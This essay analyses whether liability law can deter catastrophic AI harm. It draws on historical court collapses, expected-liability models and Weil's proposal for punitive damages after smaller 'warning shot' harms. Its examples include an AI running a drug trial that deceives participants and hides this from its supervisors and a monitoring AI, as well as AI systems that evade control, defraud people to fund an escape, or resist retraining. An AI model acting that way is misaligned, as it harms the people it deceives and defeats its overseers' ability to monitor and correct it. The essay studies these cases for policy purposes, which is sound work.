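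Union Carbide's $470 million settlement was 14 percent of what the government had demanded. The demand may have been too high, as opening demands often are. But the company had annual sales of about $8 billion, so insolvency does not explain a settlement this low. Its shares rose on the news, evidently because investors were relieved. Victims suing separately might have received more, or they might have spent decades in court.

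Victims can do better when another arrangement replaces ordinary lawsuits. The September 11 fund paid people who might have got nothing from the airlines, and Japan's rescue of TEPCO after Fukushima paid far more than the company could have. But deterrence depends on how much of the money comes from the company. The airlines contributed nothing to the September 11 fund, and Union Carbide paid a small, fixed sum that later evidence about the Bhopal injuries could not increase.

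### Rwanda after the genocide

In about 100 days from April 1994, extremists in Rwanda organised the killing of some 800,000 people. By a widely cited count, the number of judges fell from 758 to 244 and the number of prosecutors from 70 to 12. Some had died, some had fled, and some had taken part in the killing. Looters had stripped many courthouses.

The first genocide trials in Rwanda's national courts began in December 1996, more than two years after the killing ended. The prisons were already filling with suspects and eventually held more than 120,000. The ordinary courts tried about 10,000 people in the first ten years. At that pace, trying all the suspects would have taken more than a century.

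Rwanda therefore adapted gacaca, a traditional way of settling village disputes. It tested the new courts in 2002 and extended them to the whole country in 2005. About 12,000 community courts heard roughly 1.9 million cases before they closed in 2012, and about 1.3 million of those cases concerned looted or damaged property. The elected judges had little or no legal training, defendants had no lawyers, and human rights groups criticised many of the trials as unfair.

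These property cases are the closest Rwanda came to mass tort litigation. Gacaca courts could order offenders to repay what they had taken, but many offenders were judgment-proof because they had nothing to pay with. The rebuilt ordinary courts awarded damages to some survivors of the genocide, but almost none of that money was ever paid.

A company facing claims in Rwanda could have used the years without working courts to dissolve itself or move its money abroad. Foreign courts might then have helped the victims, as they can after any national disaster, but only if the victims could find the assets and pay for lawyers.

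The genocide killed a little over a tenth of Rwanda's population. The death toll alone cannot explain why the courts collapsed, because English courts survived a much deadlier disaster.

### English courts in the Black Death

Plague killed between a third and half of England's people in 1348–50. The King's Bench, one of the two main royal courts, did not sit in the summer term of 1349 "because of the Black Death", according to The National Archives' *Coram Rege Chief Justice's roll*, but had resumed by the autumn. The other, Common Pleas, handled lawsuits between private people, and a roll of its business survives from Easter term 1349, in the middle of the epidemic (The National Archives' *Chief Justice's roll, 23 Edw III, Easter term*).

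Litigation nevertheless fell steeply. Palmer (2000), in *English Law in the Age of the Black Death, 1348-1381*, measured this by the size of the Common Pleas rolls. From 1353 to 1356 they were less than 60 percent as large as in 1348, and they did not return to that level until 1365. Much of this decline may reflect the number of deaths. If 40 percent of the population dies and the survivors sue as often as before, the rolls will shrink by about 40 percent.

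Local courts also kept working. At Conisbrough in Yorkshire, the manor court met about every three weeks in 1349–50 and received at least nineteen requests to administer wills, according to the Digital Humanities Institute's *1349/50*. Norton in Hertfordshire lost at least 35 percent of its people, but its court kept admitting new tenants to land whose holders had died (Herts Memories' *Norton court book and the Black Death*). In August 1349 a London court heard a claim for money that a draper had left to his two daughters. The man who had administered the draper's estate had also died, so the claim was against that man's executor (British History Online's *Roll A 6*).

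The courts kept going partly because a medieval court needed only a judge, some jurors and parchment, and the plague did not destroy buildings or records. People also needed courts more than before, because so many landowners had died. Palmer emphasises that England already had a centralised system of royal courts, which the government could use to respond to the crisis.

The government and landowners also had strong reasons to keep the courts open. With so many workers dead, the survivors could demand higher pay, and landowners wanted to stop them. On 18 June 1349, while plague was still spreading, the government issued an order that capped wages and made breaking an employment contract a crime. The government later appointed new justices to sit four times a year in every county (Bailey, 2024, *The implementation of national labour legislation in England after the Black Death*). For a time,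 it let communities use some of the fines to offset their taxes. The order depended on unpaid local jurors to report offenders, and it ultimately failed to hold wages down.

Employers sued as well. *Labour Litigation in the Court of Common Pleas in the Fourteenth Century* (Amor, 2025) counted 61 labour cases in a sample of the court's records for the first term of 1355, and 272 for the same term of 1365. The jurors were mostly employers themselves. The court could enforce its judgments. When a Suffolk parson took on three ploughmen who had left another employer in 1367, it imprisoned him until he paid 20 marks in compensation.

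Debt was a harder problem because so many borrowers and lenders had died. Kosove (1995), reviewing Palmer's *English Law in the Age of the Black Death, 1348-1381*, explains that courts began to enforce harsher penalties against people who did not pay. Kosove doubts Palmer's view that the Crown had a single plan to preserve the social order, and thinks it may have dealt with problems as they arose.

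Later outbreaks of plague interrupted the courts only briefly. Plague cut short or prevented at least ten law terms in the fifteenth century (Payling, 2020, *Plague, prorogation and the suspension of the courts in fifteenth-century England*). In 1426 and 1438 the Crown closed the courts two weeks into the autumn term because the lawyers had fled.

This is strong evidence that mass death need not end the rule of law. It is weaker evidence that courts could make somebody pay for a catastrophe, because nobody was liable for the plague. The courts of 1349 decided who inherited a field or which farmer was entitled to a ploughman. Amor found that they hardly ever recovered large sums, and that the property they seized from employers as security was usually worth only a few shillings. Collecting hundreds of billions of dollars from one company for millions of claimants would be a different task.

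Modern courts also depend on electricity, computer networks and banks. After Katrina, Louisiana's courts digitised many of their records and arranged backups elsewhere, which protects them from floods but not from network failures. In October 2023 a cyberattack forced most Kansas state courts back to paper filing, and they needed months to restore all their systems. An AI system that attacked computer networks on a large scale could therefore disable courts while killing few people.

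Cold War governments made plans for their courts in case of nuclear war. If an attack threatened Washington, the US Supreme Court was to move to the Grove Park Inn, a hotel in the mountains of North Carolina. Britain planned to divide the country into regions under commissioners with emergency powers, including power over the courts. Officials evidently thought courts could collapse and hoped to rebuild some kind of justice quickly. But keeping order would have come well before compensation, and no attack ever tested the plans.

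### What a company expects to pay

A company that wrongly believes the courts would collapse will be as careless as one that is right. Let *q(H)* be the chance, in the company's estimation, that courts would enforce its liability after a disaster that does harm *H*. If the company has assets *A* and no insurance, its effective liability is

*q(H)* × (the smaller of *H* and *A*).

The table applies this to a company with $200 billion in assets. The values of *q* are invented.

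| Harm, *H* | Most the company could pay | Chance that courts enforce, *q* | Effective liability |
|---|---|---|---|
| $100 billion | $100 billion | 0.95 | $95 billion |
| $1 trillion | $200 billion | 0.6 | $120 billion |
| $10 trillion | $200 billion | 0.1 | $20 billion |

With these numbers, the $10 trillion disaster would cost the company less than the $100 billion one. As long as the harm is smaller than the company's assets, a worse disaster usually costs the company more. If the harm doubles, effective liability rises unless *q* falls by at least half. Once the harm exceeds the company's assets, the payment cannot grow, so any further fall in *q* reduces effective liability.

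The cap on what a company can pay leaves it indifferent to harm beyond the cap, but if *q* falls as disasters get larger, the company can prefer the larger disaster. Suppose the company has a 1 percent chance each year of causing the $10 trillion disaster, and a safety measure would limit the damage to $1 trillion. The measure would save society $90 billion a year on average. But it would raise the company's expected liability from $200 million a year to $1.2 billion, so a company that cared only about liability would refuse the measure even if it were free.

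Real companies care about more than liability. The courts that enforce claims against a company also protect its contracts, its bank accounts and its shareholders' ownership of their shares. If those courts collapsed, the company's $200 billion might be worth very little, and its owners and staff could be among the disaster's victims. The company would therefore seldom benefit from the collapse, but liability would add nothing to its other reasons for avoiding the disaster.

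Replacement by statute is more troubling, because a company can keep its assets when a government limits what it owes. For a company that weighs outcomes by their averages, a law that makes it pay 14 percent of its liability has the same effect as a 14 percent chance of paying all of it.

The size of a disaster is also a poor guide to *q*. COVID-19 killed more than a million Americans, a loss of over $14 trillion at $14.2 million per death, yet American courts slowed down without collapsing. The invented 0.1 for a $10 trillion disaster could therefore be far too low for a pandemic, but too high for a smaller disaster that disabled the government or the banks.

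Even courts that are working normally can fail to enforce a judgment. In March 2025 a federal court in Missouri ordered China to pay the state about $24 billion for hoarding protective equipment early in the pandemic. China had taken no part in the case and rejected the judgment, so Missouri had to look for Chinese property it could seize. Victims of an AI developer with most of its assets abroad could face the same difficulty.

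A company can influence *q* after the disaster. The airlines began asking Congress for help within days of the September 11 attacks, and they got it because the country needed them to keep flying. An equally indispensable frontier developer could make the same argument, and its managers would know this when deciding how much to spend on safety.

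## Harms that leave nobody to sue

"There is no one to bring a lawsuit over human extinction," Weil wrote in the magazine Noema. English courts kept operating after the Black Death because enough judges, jurors and heirs survived, but extinction would leave none.

### The extinction argument

The argument that liability cannot deter extinction runs as follows.

1. Liability deters a company by threatening to take its money after it has done harm.
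2. Taking the money requires a claimant to sue, a defendant to pay and a court to enforce the order.
3. Extinction would leave no claimants, defendants or courts.
4. The threat of damages for extinction therefore gives a company no extra reason to prevent it.

In disasters smaller than extinction, richer defendants and stronger courts both help. After a $1 trillion disaster, the company with $200 billion in assets had an effective liability of $120 billion. Insurance that doubled what the company could pay would raise that to $240 billion. Courts with better backups might raise the chance of enforcement from 60 to 90 percent, and the effective liability to $180 billion. After extinction the chance of enforcement is zero, so the effective liability is zero however much the company could pay.

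The argument applies only to payments that depend on the extinction itself. In *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk*, Tan (2025) agrees that a penalty triggered by extinction would be useless, but proposes that AI developers pay a deposit before releasing a system. A developer would lose the deposit if it released the system without an independent safety certificate, whether or not any harm followed. This could deter developers because someone would collect the penalty while people were still alive, but it is closer to a fine than to damages. Fear of lawsuits over smaller accidents might also lead a company to fix a flaw that could have killed everyone. Punitive damages for smaller harms rely on such shared flaws to reduce the risk of extinction.

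### When people survive but lose control

Suppose an AI system takes over banks, power grids and weapons, and nobody can shut it down. Billions of people might still be alive with good legal claims against the developer, and judges might still hear them. But if the system controls the banks, courts will not be able to enforce payment. Suing the system would be pointless, since it is not a legal person and would have no reason to obey a judgment.

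A company might also keep control of such a system and use it to defy the state. Andrew Leigh, an economist and Australian minister, warns in the Australian Treasury lecture *The economics of human extinction* (2026) that a corporation with AI far beyond human ability could gain so large an advantage that political correction would stop working. Such a company could ignore its own country's courts as China ignored Missouri's judgment. Its owners would survive and probably be richer, so fear for their own lives would not restrain them.

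Loss of control differs from extinction because legal claims would remain. If people regained control after ten years, they could reopen the courts and seize whatever the company still owned. There may therefore be some chance of enforcement, and governments could raise it by making sure they can always shut a system down. A company that expected the loss of control to be permanent would still treat its liability as zero.

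### Whose loss the law counts

Wrongful death law already depends on survivors. In *Baker v Bolton and others*, an English case of 1808, a husband and wife were thrown from the roof of a coach, and she later died. He sued for the loss of her "comfort, fellowship, and assistance". The judge, Lord Ellenborough, said that in a civil court "the death of a human being could not be complained ...". He told the jury to consider only the husband's bruises, and his distress and loss of her company up to the moment she died.

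Death also ended any claim the victim could have brought, according to Hearsay, an Australian legal journal. A careless coachman who owed damages for breaking someone's leg therefore owed nothing if he killed them. Parliament changed this in 1846 by letting relatives in England and Wales recover damages for a death (Wikipedia's *Fatal Accidents Act 1846*). A Massachusetts court still followed the old rule in 1848 (Counsel Stack's *Carey v. Berkshire Railroad*), and most American states needed statutes to change it.

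These statutes gave particular survivors a new claim. New York's statute named "the widow and next of kin", so a husband could not sue on his own behalf over his wife's death. Many places now also let a victim's estate claim for what the victim suffered before dying, but an estate needs a living person to manage it and living heirs to receive the money.

Because the claims belong to survivors, they can shrink as a disaster grows, long before everyone is dead. Suppose each death costs the victim's relatives $5 million in total, and a disaster kills a fraction *f* of a population of *N* people at random. The same fraction of the relatives will die, so the surviving relatives' claims add up to

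*N* × *f*(1 − *f*) × $5 million.

This total is largest when half the population dies. A disaster that killed 90 percent of people would produce the same total as one that killed 10 percent. In practice, claims might shrink faster because disasters often kill whole households, or more slowly where the law lets distant relatives claim.

People who are never born have no claim. Courts once refused to let children sue over injuries they had suffered in the womb. American courts now generally allow these suits if the child is born alive, but the claim still requires a child. Leigh points out that future people cannot vote, buy insurance or sue, although extinction would deprive them of their entire lives.

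Whether the law is overlooking a harm here is a philosophical question. Derek Parfit used the term "person-affecting" for the view that an outcome is worse only if it is worse for somebody. On that view, people who never exist lose nothing. On the total view, every happy life that extinction prevents counts as a loss, and those lives could vastly outnumber the 8.2 billion people now alive.

### Developers would die too

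The main objection to worrying about this gap is that even without the threat of a lawsuit, a developer has a reason not to destroy the world, because its managers, staff and shareholders would die with everyone else. Weil accepted on AXRP that this is bad for them, but said they would not feel it "as much as killing eight billion people".

The value of a statistical life, $14.2 million, gives a rough measure of the cost of a risk of death. A 1-in-10,000 chance of death costs $1,420 for one person and about $11.6 trillion for all 8.2 billion people.

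Suppose a company worth $1.75 trillion, about what Anthropic was worth after its first day of trading, can raise its value by 1 percent by releasing a model that carries this risk. The shareholdings in the table are invented.

| Who | Cost of the risk | Gain from the release |
|---|---|---|
| Employee with a millionth of the shares | $1,420 | $17,500 |
| Founder with 2 percent of the shares | $1,420 | $350 million |
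| Everyone alive | $11.6 trillion | $17.5 billion for shareholders, plus any benefit to others |

The employee gains twelve times what the risk costs them. A rich founder would probably pay more than the average person to stay alive, but even if we value the founder's life at $1 billion, the risk costs the founder only $100,000. The release is worthwhile for the world as a whole only if people outside the company gain more than $11 trillion from it.

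The objection is much stronger for large risks. If the employee thought the chance of extinction was 10 percent, their own stake would be at least $1.4 million, eighty times the gain. The true figure would be higher, because few people would accept a 50 percent chance of death for $7.1 million. Selfish people who believe a release is that dangerous should refuse to go ahead.

Yet Dario Amodei puts the risk at 10 to 25 percent and continues to run Anthropic. Competition is one possible explanation. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) reports that Elon Musk has indicated he joined the race because he believes it would happen without him. Someone who expects a rival to release an equally dangerous system would see no safety benefit in holding back.

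Tan models this as a race between two competitors. Let π be the probability that the system is safe, *V* the prize for releasing it first, *I* the cost of doing so, and *D* what each competitor loses in a catastrophe. If the winner takes the whole prize, the payoffs are

- release first: π*V* − (1 − π)*D* − *I*
- let the rival release: −(1 − π)*D*.

The expected loss from a catastrophe is the same whether a competitor or its rival goes first, so it doesn't affect the choice. The competitor prefers to go first whenever π*V*, the chance of safety times the prize, exceeds the cost *I*. With a 90 percent chance of safety, a $100 billion prize and a $50 billion cost, it goes first whether the damage *D* is $1 billion or the end of the world. If it believes its own system is safer than its rival's, a larger *D* makes it more eager to go first.

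The result holds only if the rival's release is coming anyway and waiting would not make it safer. If one company's delay gave others time for safety research, or led them to slow down too, *D* would matter again.

Gan (2026), in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, models three companies whose speed affects the danger, and still finds that the prospect of shared ruin slows them too little. A catastrophe caused by any one company wipes out what all three would have earned, but each ignores the losses its speed may impose on the other two and hopes to beat them to market. They complete the most dangerous stage of development in 18 months, with a 75 percent chance of catastrophe. A common rule that maximised their joint profits would extend this stage to 69 months and cut the chance to 6 percent. The 75 percent is an assumption taken from another group's scenario, so only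 the comparison between the two outcomes is informative. Even the common rule leaves out losses to anyone other than the three companies.

Altruism could deter people far more than self-interest. Suppose the founder in the table cares about a stranger's life 1/33,000 as much as their own. Across 8.2 billion strangers, that concern makes the 1-in-10,000 risk cost the founder about $350 million, which cancels the gain. Much weaker concern would be enough to cancel the employee's gain.

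But an altruist also counts the good the model might do. A 1-in-10,000 risk of extinction means an expected 820,000 deaths. A founder who expected the model to prevent a million deaths through better medicine would still release it, unless they also gave weight to future generations. And few people care about strangers in proportion to how many are at risk. Altruism may explain why some developers are careful, but it is an unreliable safeguard when the least worried company makes the decision.

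Developers who put the risk near zero are the hardest to deter. If a founder puts the risk of extinction at 1 in a billion, the founder's own expected loss is about a cent, and everyone's combined is $116 million, which is less than the founder's gain. Even if courts could collect after extinction, liability would do little to deter these developers, because they don't expect to cause a disaster they would owe damages for.

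Expert opinion varies enough to allow such confidence. Leigh cites a survey by Grace and colleagues in which 2,778 AI researchers gave a median estimate of 5 or 10 percent, depending on the wording, for extinction or similarly permanent disempowerment, but published estimates go down to zero. The people who remain at a developer may also be more confident than those who leave. Semafor's *How do you price the end of the world?* (2026) reports that a researcher quit Anthropic in September 2026, warning that the leading developers were "gambling with our lives". A colleague who put the odds of extinction above 10 percent also spoke up, so far from all of the worried researchers leave.

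### Putting a price on everyone

The $11.6 trillion figure is the value of a statistical life multiplied by the number of people alive. In the best-known attempt to price extinction, *Catastrophe* (2004), the American judge Richard Posner put the cost at a surprisingly low $600 trillion. He is the father of Eric Posner, who wrote *Dollars and Death* with Sunstein. *The Big One*, Parson's (2007) review of *Catastrophe*, explains how Richard Posner reached this and other totals.

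| Disaster | Deaths counted | Value per death | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Asteroid that kills everyone | 6 billion, doubled for future lives | $50,000 | $600 trillion |
| Smaller asteroid | 1.5 billion | $2 million | $3 quadrillion |
| Biological attack on the United States | 100 million | $7 million | $1 quadrillion |

The last total includes $300 trillion for pain and suffering, according to Reason. By these figures, the death of everyone on Earth would cost less than the death of 100 million Americans.

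The anomaly arises because Posner cut the value of a life a hundredfold for risks below one in a million, partly because he thought people tend to ignore remote dangers. Parson found none of Posner's reasons "remotely persuasive". People often exaggerate remote dangers they dread, and the ordinary method already accounts for a small probability. If a life is worth $5 million, removing a 1-in-10-million risk of death is worth 50 cents, and Posner's adjustment would reduce that to half a cent. However, Posner used the adjustment only to produce low estimates, so a higher value of life would strengthen the case for more protection.

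Without the adjustment, $14.2 million for each of 8.2 billion people comes to $116 quadrillion, roughly a thousand years of world output. Nobody could pay that, and a value inferred from small risks is a poor guide when death is certain. A better approach is to value a small risk to everyone, as the economist Charles Jones (2025) does in *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?* At $10 million a life, removing a 1 percent risk is worth $100,000 to each American, more than the country produces per person in a year. Most versions of his model justify spending at least 1 percent of national output a year on reducing the risk, even if future generations count for nothing. Chevalier (2025), in *Existential AI risk*, accepts the conclusion but observes that Jones does not say who would spend the money.

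An American value of life is also too high for most of the world. The Harvard Crimson explains that Posner did not simply multiply $7 million by the world's population, partly because workers in poor countries accept danger for less pay. Many people find it repugnant to value lives by income, but the comparison with the developer's gain hardly depends on whether we do. If the average value worldwide were a fifth of the American one, a 1-in-10,000 risk would still cost $2.3 trillion.

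Future lives make a much larger difference. Posner's doubling is arbitrary, but discounting the future, the usual alternative, also has strange results. Leigh calculates that at a discount rate of 5 percent a year, one life today outweighs 8 billion lives 500 years from now.

In *The Economics of p(doom)*, Growiec and Prettner (2025) calculate how much extinction risk a planner seeking the greatest total welfare over time would accept, without putting a price on each life. If AI raised economic growth to 30 percent a year, the planner would accept a one-off risk of extinction only if it were below 0.28 percent. That limit is 28 times the 1-in-10,000 risk, so even a cost of $11.6 trillion can be worth bearing if the benefits are large enough. The limit is also far below Amodei's estimate.

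Some critics reject any attempt to put a dollar figure on such harms. An essay from the Mises Institute, which opposes this kind of economics, treats the $600 trillion figure as proof that the method is absurd. But without a figure, a company weighing a release will count its profits in dollars and the risk to everyone else as zero.

Parson's more practical complaint is that the probabilities are too uncertain for the calculations to settle much. When physicists assessed whether a particle collider in New York State might destroy the Earth, one team's upper limits on the yearly risk ranged from 1 in 50,000 to 1 in 500 billion, depending on its assumptions. The highest limit is ten million times the lowest, whereas the higher value of a life, $14.2 million, is only 284 times Posner's $50,000. A court that wanted to charge a developer for the risk of extinction would have far more trouble agreeing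 on the odds than on the value of a life.

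## Charging for the risk before the disaster: punitive damages for smaller harms

A court can collect nothing after human extinction, but it can make a company pay for a smaller accident that has the same cause. *Tort Law as a Tool for Mitigating Catastrophic Risk from Artificial Intelligence* (Weil, 2024) proposes that courts add punitive damages in the smaller case for the risk of the catastrophe. These damages would apply when an AI system does compensable harm, meaning harm for which a court could in practice make someone pay, and the way it happened suggests that the system could easily have caused a catastrophe. Weil observed on AXRP that criminal law does something similar when it punishes attempted murder more severely than an ordinary assault.

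Weil's proposal extends a 1998 argument by Shavell and A. Mitchell Polinsky that punitive damages should make up for the times when a wrongdoer escapes liability. If a company pays for only one in four of the injuries it causes, a court should charge it four times the harm in the case that succeeds. They were concerned with injuries that had happened but that nobody had proved, while Weil applies the same reasoning to disasters that have not happened and after which nobody could collect damages.

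### A drug trial that could have gone worse

Weil's main example is an AI system that runs a clinical trial of a risky new drug. The system has trouble recruiting volunteers honestly, but instead of telling its human supervisors, it deceives or pressures people into taking part. It hides this from the supervisors and from a second AI system assigned to monitor it. Some of the participants become seriously ill and sue.

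The people who deployed the system presumably expected it to follow their instructions. It did not, and Weil thinks they were lucky that the harm was not greater. The system's goal may have been only to finish this one trial, or it may have understood too little about its situation to wait for a better opportunity. A system with larger goals might have behaved well until it could do far more damage. The trial is therefore a warning shot, a smaller harm that reveals the danger of a much larger one.

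In Weil's numerical example, a hundred volunteers each suffer $100,000 of harm, and the jury finds that deploying the system carried a 0.2 percent chance of a catastrophe costing $1 trillion. The volunteers receive $10 million in compensation between them. The expected harm from the catastrophe was $2 billion, so they also share $2 billion in punitive damages, or $20 million each.

Suppose the company has $200 billion in assets and could halve the chance of the catastrophe by spending $600 million. This would save society $1 billion on average. If the company paid nothing until the catastrophe happened, the precaution would save it only $200 million on average, so it would not spend the money. If the company is sure that a smaller harm will come first, and that a jury will then charge it for the whole risk, the precaution saves it another $1 billion in punitive damages, so it would spend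 the money. Weil's figure is slightly too high for this company, which already expects to lose its $200 billion if the catastrophe happens. Punitive damages for the $800 billion it could not pay would be $1.6 billion.

### The formula

The $2 billion was easy to divide because every volunteer suffered the same harm. For other cases, Weil gives a formula in *How Technical AI Safety Researchers Can Help Implement Punitive Damages*. The punitive damages for one claimant are

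*S* = *N* × (*CP*/*CT*) × (*EP*/*EA*).

The terms are:

- *N*: the total non-compensable harm that the company should have expected from its conduct, meaning harm for which nobody could collect an award.
- *CP*: the claimant's compensatory damages.
- *CT*: the total compensable harm, to all claimants together.
- *EP*: the elasticity of the uninsurable risk with respect to the claimant's injury. It measures how far precautions against that kind of injury would also reduce the risk of catastrophe. If precautions that halve the expected injury also halve the risk of catastrophe, *EP* is 1. If they reduce that risk by only 10 percent, it is 0.2.
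- *EA*: the average of this elasticity over all the compensable harms.

Suppose a system carries a one-in-a-million chance of human extinction. At $14.2 million a person, or $116 quadrillion for everyone, *N* is about $116 billion, even without counting future generations. If the system does $200 million of compensable harm and one claimant suffers $2 million of it, that claimant's share, *CP*/*CT*, is 1 percent. If the claimant's injury is typical, *EP*/*EA* is 1 and the punitive damages are $1.16 billion.

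Now suppose half of the $200 million in harm fell on volunteers whom the system deceived, and half on volunteers injured by an ordinary error in calculating doses. Precautions against deception would do much more to prevent a catastrophe than precautions against dosing errors, so the elasticity is 0.75 for the deceived volunteers and 0.25 for the others, with an average of 0.5. A deceived volunteer with $2 million of harm receives 1.5 times the typical award, or about $1.75 billion, while someone with the same loss from a dosing error receives half the typical award, or about $580 million. The awards still total $116 billion.

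These are enormous sums for people who have already received full compensation. But the company's incentive depends on how much it pays, so the money can go elsewhere. Weil suggests putting part of it into a fund for AI safety, and several American states already keep a share of punitive damages.

A court would also have to decide where compensable harm ends. Weil said on AXRP that insurance policies tend to stop at around $10 billion, although the paper assumes a limit of $1 trillion. Weil would start with a low limit and let a company raise it by showing it can buy more cover. A company with a $100 billion policy would pay ordinary damages for harms up to that amount, and only the risk of larger harms would count towards *N*.

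### When the smaller harm might not happen

Weil defines *CT* in two ways. In the formula, *CT* is the compensable harm that the company should have *expected*, but when Weil explains how to estimate it, *CT* is the harm that the system has "actually done". The two are the same if the smaller harm is certain. Otherwise, the choice between them can change what a company expects to pay by a factor of ten or more.

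Suppose there is a 10 percent chance that the system will do $200 million of compensable harm, and otherwise it will do none. The expected harm is $20 million. If *CT* is $20 million, a claimant with $2 million of harm accounts for a tenth of *CT*, and the claimants together receive ten times *N*, or $1.16 trillion. The company owes that amount only one time in ten, so it pays *N* on average. If *CT* is the actual harm of $200 million, the claimants together receive *N*, and the company pays only a tenth of *N* on average.

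The table shows both versions for a company worth $1.75 trillion.

| Chance of a smaller harm | Bill if *CT* is expected harm | Average payment | Bill if *CT* is harm done | Average payment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | $116 billion | $116 billion | $116 billion | $116 billion |
| 50% | $233 billion | $116 billion | $116 billion | $58 billion |
| 10% | $1.16 trillion | $116 billion | $116 billion | $11.6 billion |
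| 1% | $11.6 trillion | $17.5 billion | $116 billion | $1.2 billion |

Expected harm is the better choice for deterrence, because it keeps the average payment at *N* even when the smaller harm is unlikely. But it is harder for the jury to apply, because jurors would have to estimate how likely the smaller harm was when they know for certain only that it happened. The damages also grow as the smaller harm becomes less likely, until the company cannot pay them. In the last row, the company owes $11.6 trillion and can pay $1.75 trillion.

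### When the bill exceeds the company

If *r* is the chance that a smaller harm comes first, *A* is the most the company can pay, and *CT* is the expected harm, then the company's average payment in punitive damages is the smaller of *N* and *r* × *A*.

This explains a rule of thumb that Weil gives in Noema. If there are 1,000 warning shots for every catastrophe, punitive damages can deal with harms up to 1,000 times the largest insurable loss. If there are only 10, they will probably fail for the most extreme risks. If *c* is the chance of the catastrophe and *H* is its cost, then *N* = *c* × *H*. The company pays all of *N* only if *r* × *A* is at least *c* × *H*, so *r*/*c*, the number of warning shots per catastrophe, must be at least *H*/*A*. Extinction would cost about 67,000 times what a $1.75 trillion company is worth, so there would have to be at least about 67,000 warning shots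 for every extinction.

Even if a smaller harm is certain, a company worth $1.75 trillion can pay the whole of *N* only while the risk of extinction is below about 1 in 67,000. At higher risks, it is judgment-proof again. If its model carried a 1-in-10,000 risk, *N* would be $11.6 trillion. A precaution that halved the risk would reduce *N* to $5.8 trillion, but the company would still lose everything, so the punitive damages would give it no reason to take the precaution. At a 10 percent risk, the low end of Dario Amodei's estimate for AI as a whole, the company could pay about 0.015 percent of *N*.

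Insolvency weakens punitive damages less when the company is deciding whether to release the model at all. Suppose the release would raise the company's value by 1 percent, or $17.5 billion. If the company would lose everything it owns after the first warning shot, releasing the model loses money on average whenever the chance of a warning shot exceeds 1 percent. So for the largest risks, Weil's punitive damages could deter a company from releasing a dangerous model, but would not reward it for making the model somewhat less dangerous. That might be good enough, since few people would want a company to release a model with a 1-in-20,000 chance of killing everyone.

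### Catastrophes without warning shots

Punitive damages for smaller harms deter a company only if it expects that such harms may come before a disaster. Daniel Filan, who interviewed Weil on AXRP, worried that a very capable AI system would either behave well or do something terrible and get away with it, so courts would catch only the systems that are bad at hiding.

Weil replied that a dangerous system might reveal itself early for several reasons. It might pursue only a short-term goal, like the system in the drug trial, so that later discovery would not matter to it. It might defraud people online to pay for an escape from human control, then fail to escape. Or it might act before it was ready because it expected its developers to retrain it and change its goals. Punitive damages could deter companies even if few or no such cases occurred, as long as companies thought one was likely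 enough to be worth preventing.

OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face and did little lasting damage, which suggests that current systems produce warning shots. But today's systems are a weak guide to a system that could hide its intentions from everyone. Weil (2024) concedes in *The limits of liability* that punitive damages will not make a company more careful about a particular kind of catastrophe if it can be confident that kind would come without warning.

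In *Insuring Uninsurable Risks from AI*, Trout (2024) also doubts that the smaller harms would be easy to find, and would rather have developers pay the government a fee based on the risk. But Trout's other work relies on a similar link between lesser events and worse ones. In *Liability and Insurance for Catastrophic Losses*, Trout (2024) would make developers liable for events that "easily could have caused" catastrophic losses as well as for those that did. Trout later argued that preventing lesser catastrophes should also reduce the risk of extinction, to the extent that the two are correlated. The disagreement is therefore mostly about whether a court can measure the link in a particular case.

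### Hiding the symptoms

A company could also respond to punitive damages by preventing the small accidents but not reducing the large risk. For example, it might train a system to avoid the kinds of deception that patients notice, without making it any more honest. Weil calls this a "Goodhart problem", after the principle that a measure stops being useful once people aim at it.

Weil's answer is to weight the elasticities heavily, so that punitive damages fall mainly on injuries whose prevention would also make a catastrophe less likely. The formula does this only in part. Its ratio *EP*/*EA* compares the elasticity of a claimant's injury with the average, which determines how claimants divide the money but not how much the company pays in total. If every injury had an elasticity of 0.01, *EP*/*EA* would be 1 for each claimant and the company would still owe the whole of *N*. It could then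 gain a great deal from precautions that prevented the injuries but barely reduced the likelihood of a catastrophe.

Suppose a company worth $1.75 trillion can install a filter that cuts the chance of a smaller harm from 50 percent to 5 percent. The filter has no effect on the one-in-a-million risk of extinction, so *N* stays at $116 billion. If *CT* is the harm done, the average payment falls from $58 billion to $6 billion, and the company saves $52 billion even though extinction is just as likely. If *CT* is expected harm, the bill after an accident rises tenfold, to $2.3 trillion. That increase would cancel the saving if the company could pay it in full, but it can pay only $1.75 trillion, so its average payment still falls from $116 billion to about $88 billion.

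Weil acknowledges that a company could escape punitive damages by eliminating all compensable harm. On these numbers, it could gain long before that point. Fewer small accidents would be good in themselves, but they would also leave everyone with less warning.

Ramakrishnan argues that the prospect of liability also gives developers a reason not to investigate or disclose the risks of their own systems, although society depends heavily on them to discover those risks. Under Weil's proposal, an internal report that put the risk of extinction at 1 in 10,000 could cost a company everything it owns. Weil tries to prevent this problem by defining *N* to include what the company *should* have known, so that a company could not reduce its damages by not investigating. But a claimant who had the report would have a much easier case than one who had to prove that a careful company would have written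 it.

### What the jury would have to estimate

In an American trial the jury would normally set the damages. Weil expects the two sides to call experts who disagree about whether the system came close to catastrophe. Juries already award damages for pain and suffering, which nobody can measure exactly, but they rarely have to judge the probability of something that has never happened.

Weil suggests using tests of AI models to estimate *N*. For each way a system might cause a catastrophe, evaluators would estimate the chance that it has the necessary abilities and the chance that it would use them. If there is a 1 percent chance that a system could design a pandemic virus, and a 1-in-10,000 chance that it would do so if it could, the risk from that route is one in a million. Adding up the expected harm from the routes they identify gives a minimum for *N*, since evaluators will miss some.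 A tendency to deceive people, seek power or resist being shut down would point to a higher figure.

The jury would have to judge the risk as it looked when the company trained or deployed the system. Hindsight could mislead jurors in either direction. The accident makes it more likely that the system was badly flawed all along, but it also makes a catastrophe from that system less likely, because the company will probably withdraw it. Weil would let evaluators use the accident to decide which dangers to study, but not to change their estimates of how likely those dangers had been. How the system failed could still help show what the company knew, or should have known, beforehand.

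Reasonable estimates of the risk could differ enormously. The physicists' range for the particle collider, from 1 in 50,000 to 1 in 500 billion, would put *N* anywhere between $233,000 and $2.3 trillion. Trout therefore expects courts' estimates to be ad hoc, to vary widely, and to leave out much of the available information.

Weil replies that any policy that reduces the risk from AI depends on some estimate of that risk, and that a jury makes its estimate after seeing how a system failed, when more is known. This is a fair point, but a jury has to name a sum, while a regulator can often manage with a rougher figure. To require a $1 billion precaution that halves the risk, a regulator needs to know only that the expected harm is above $2 billion.

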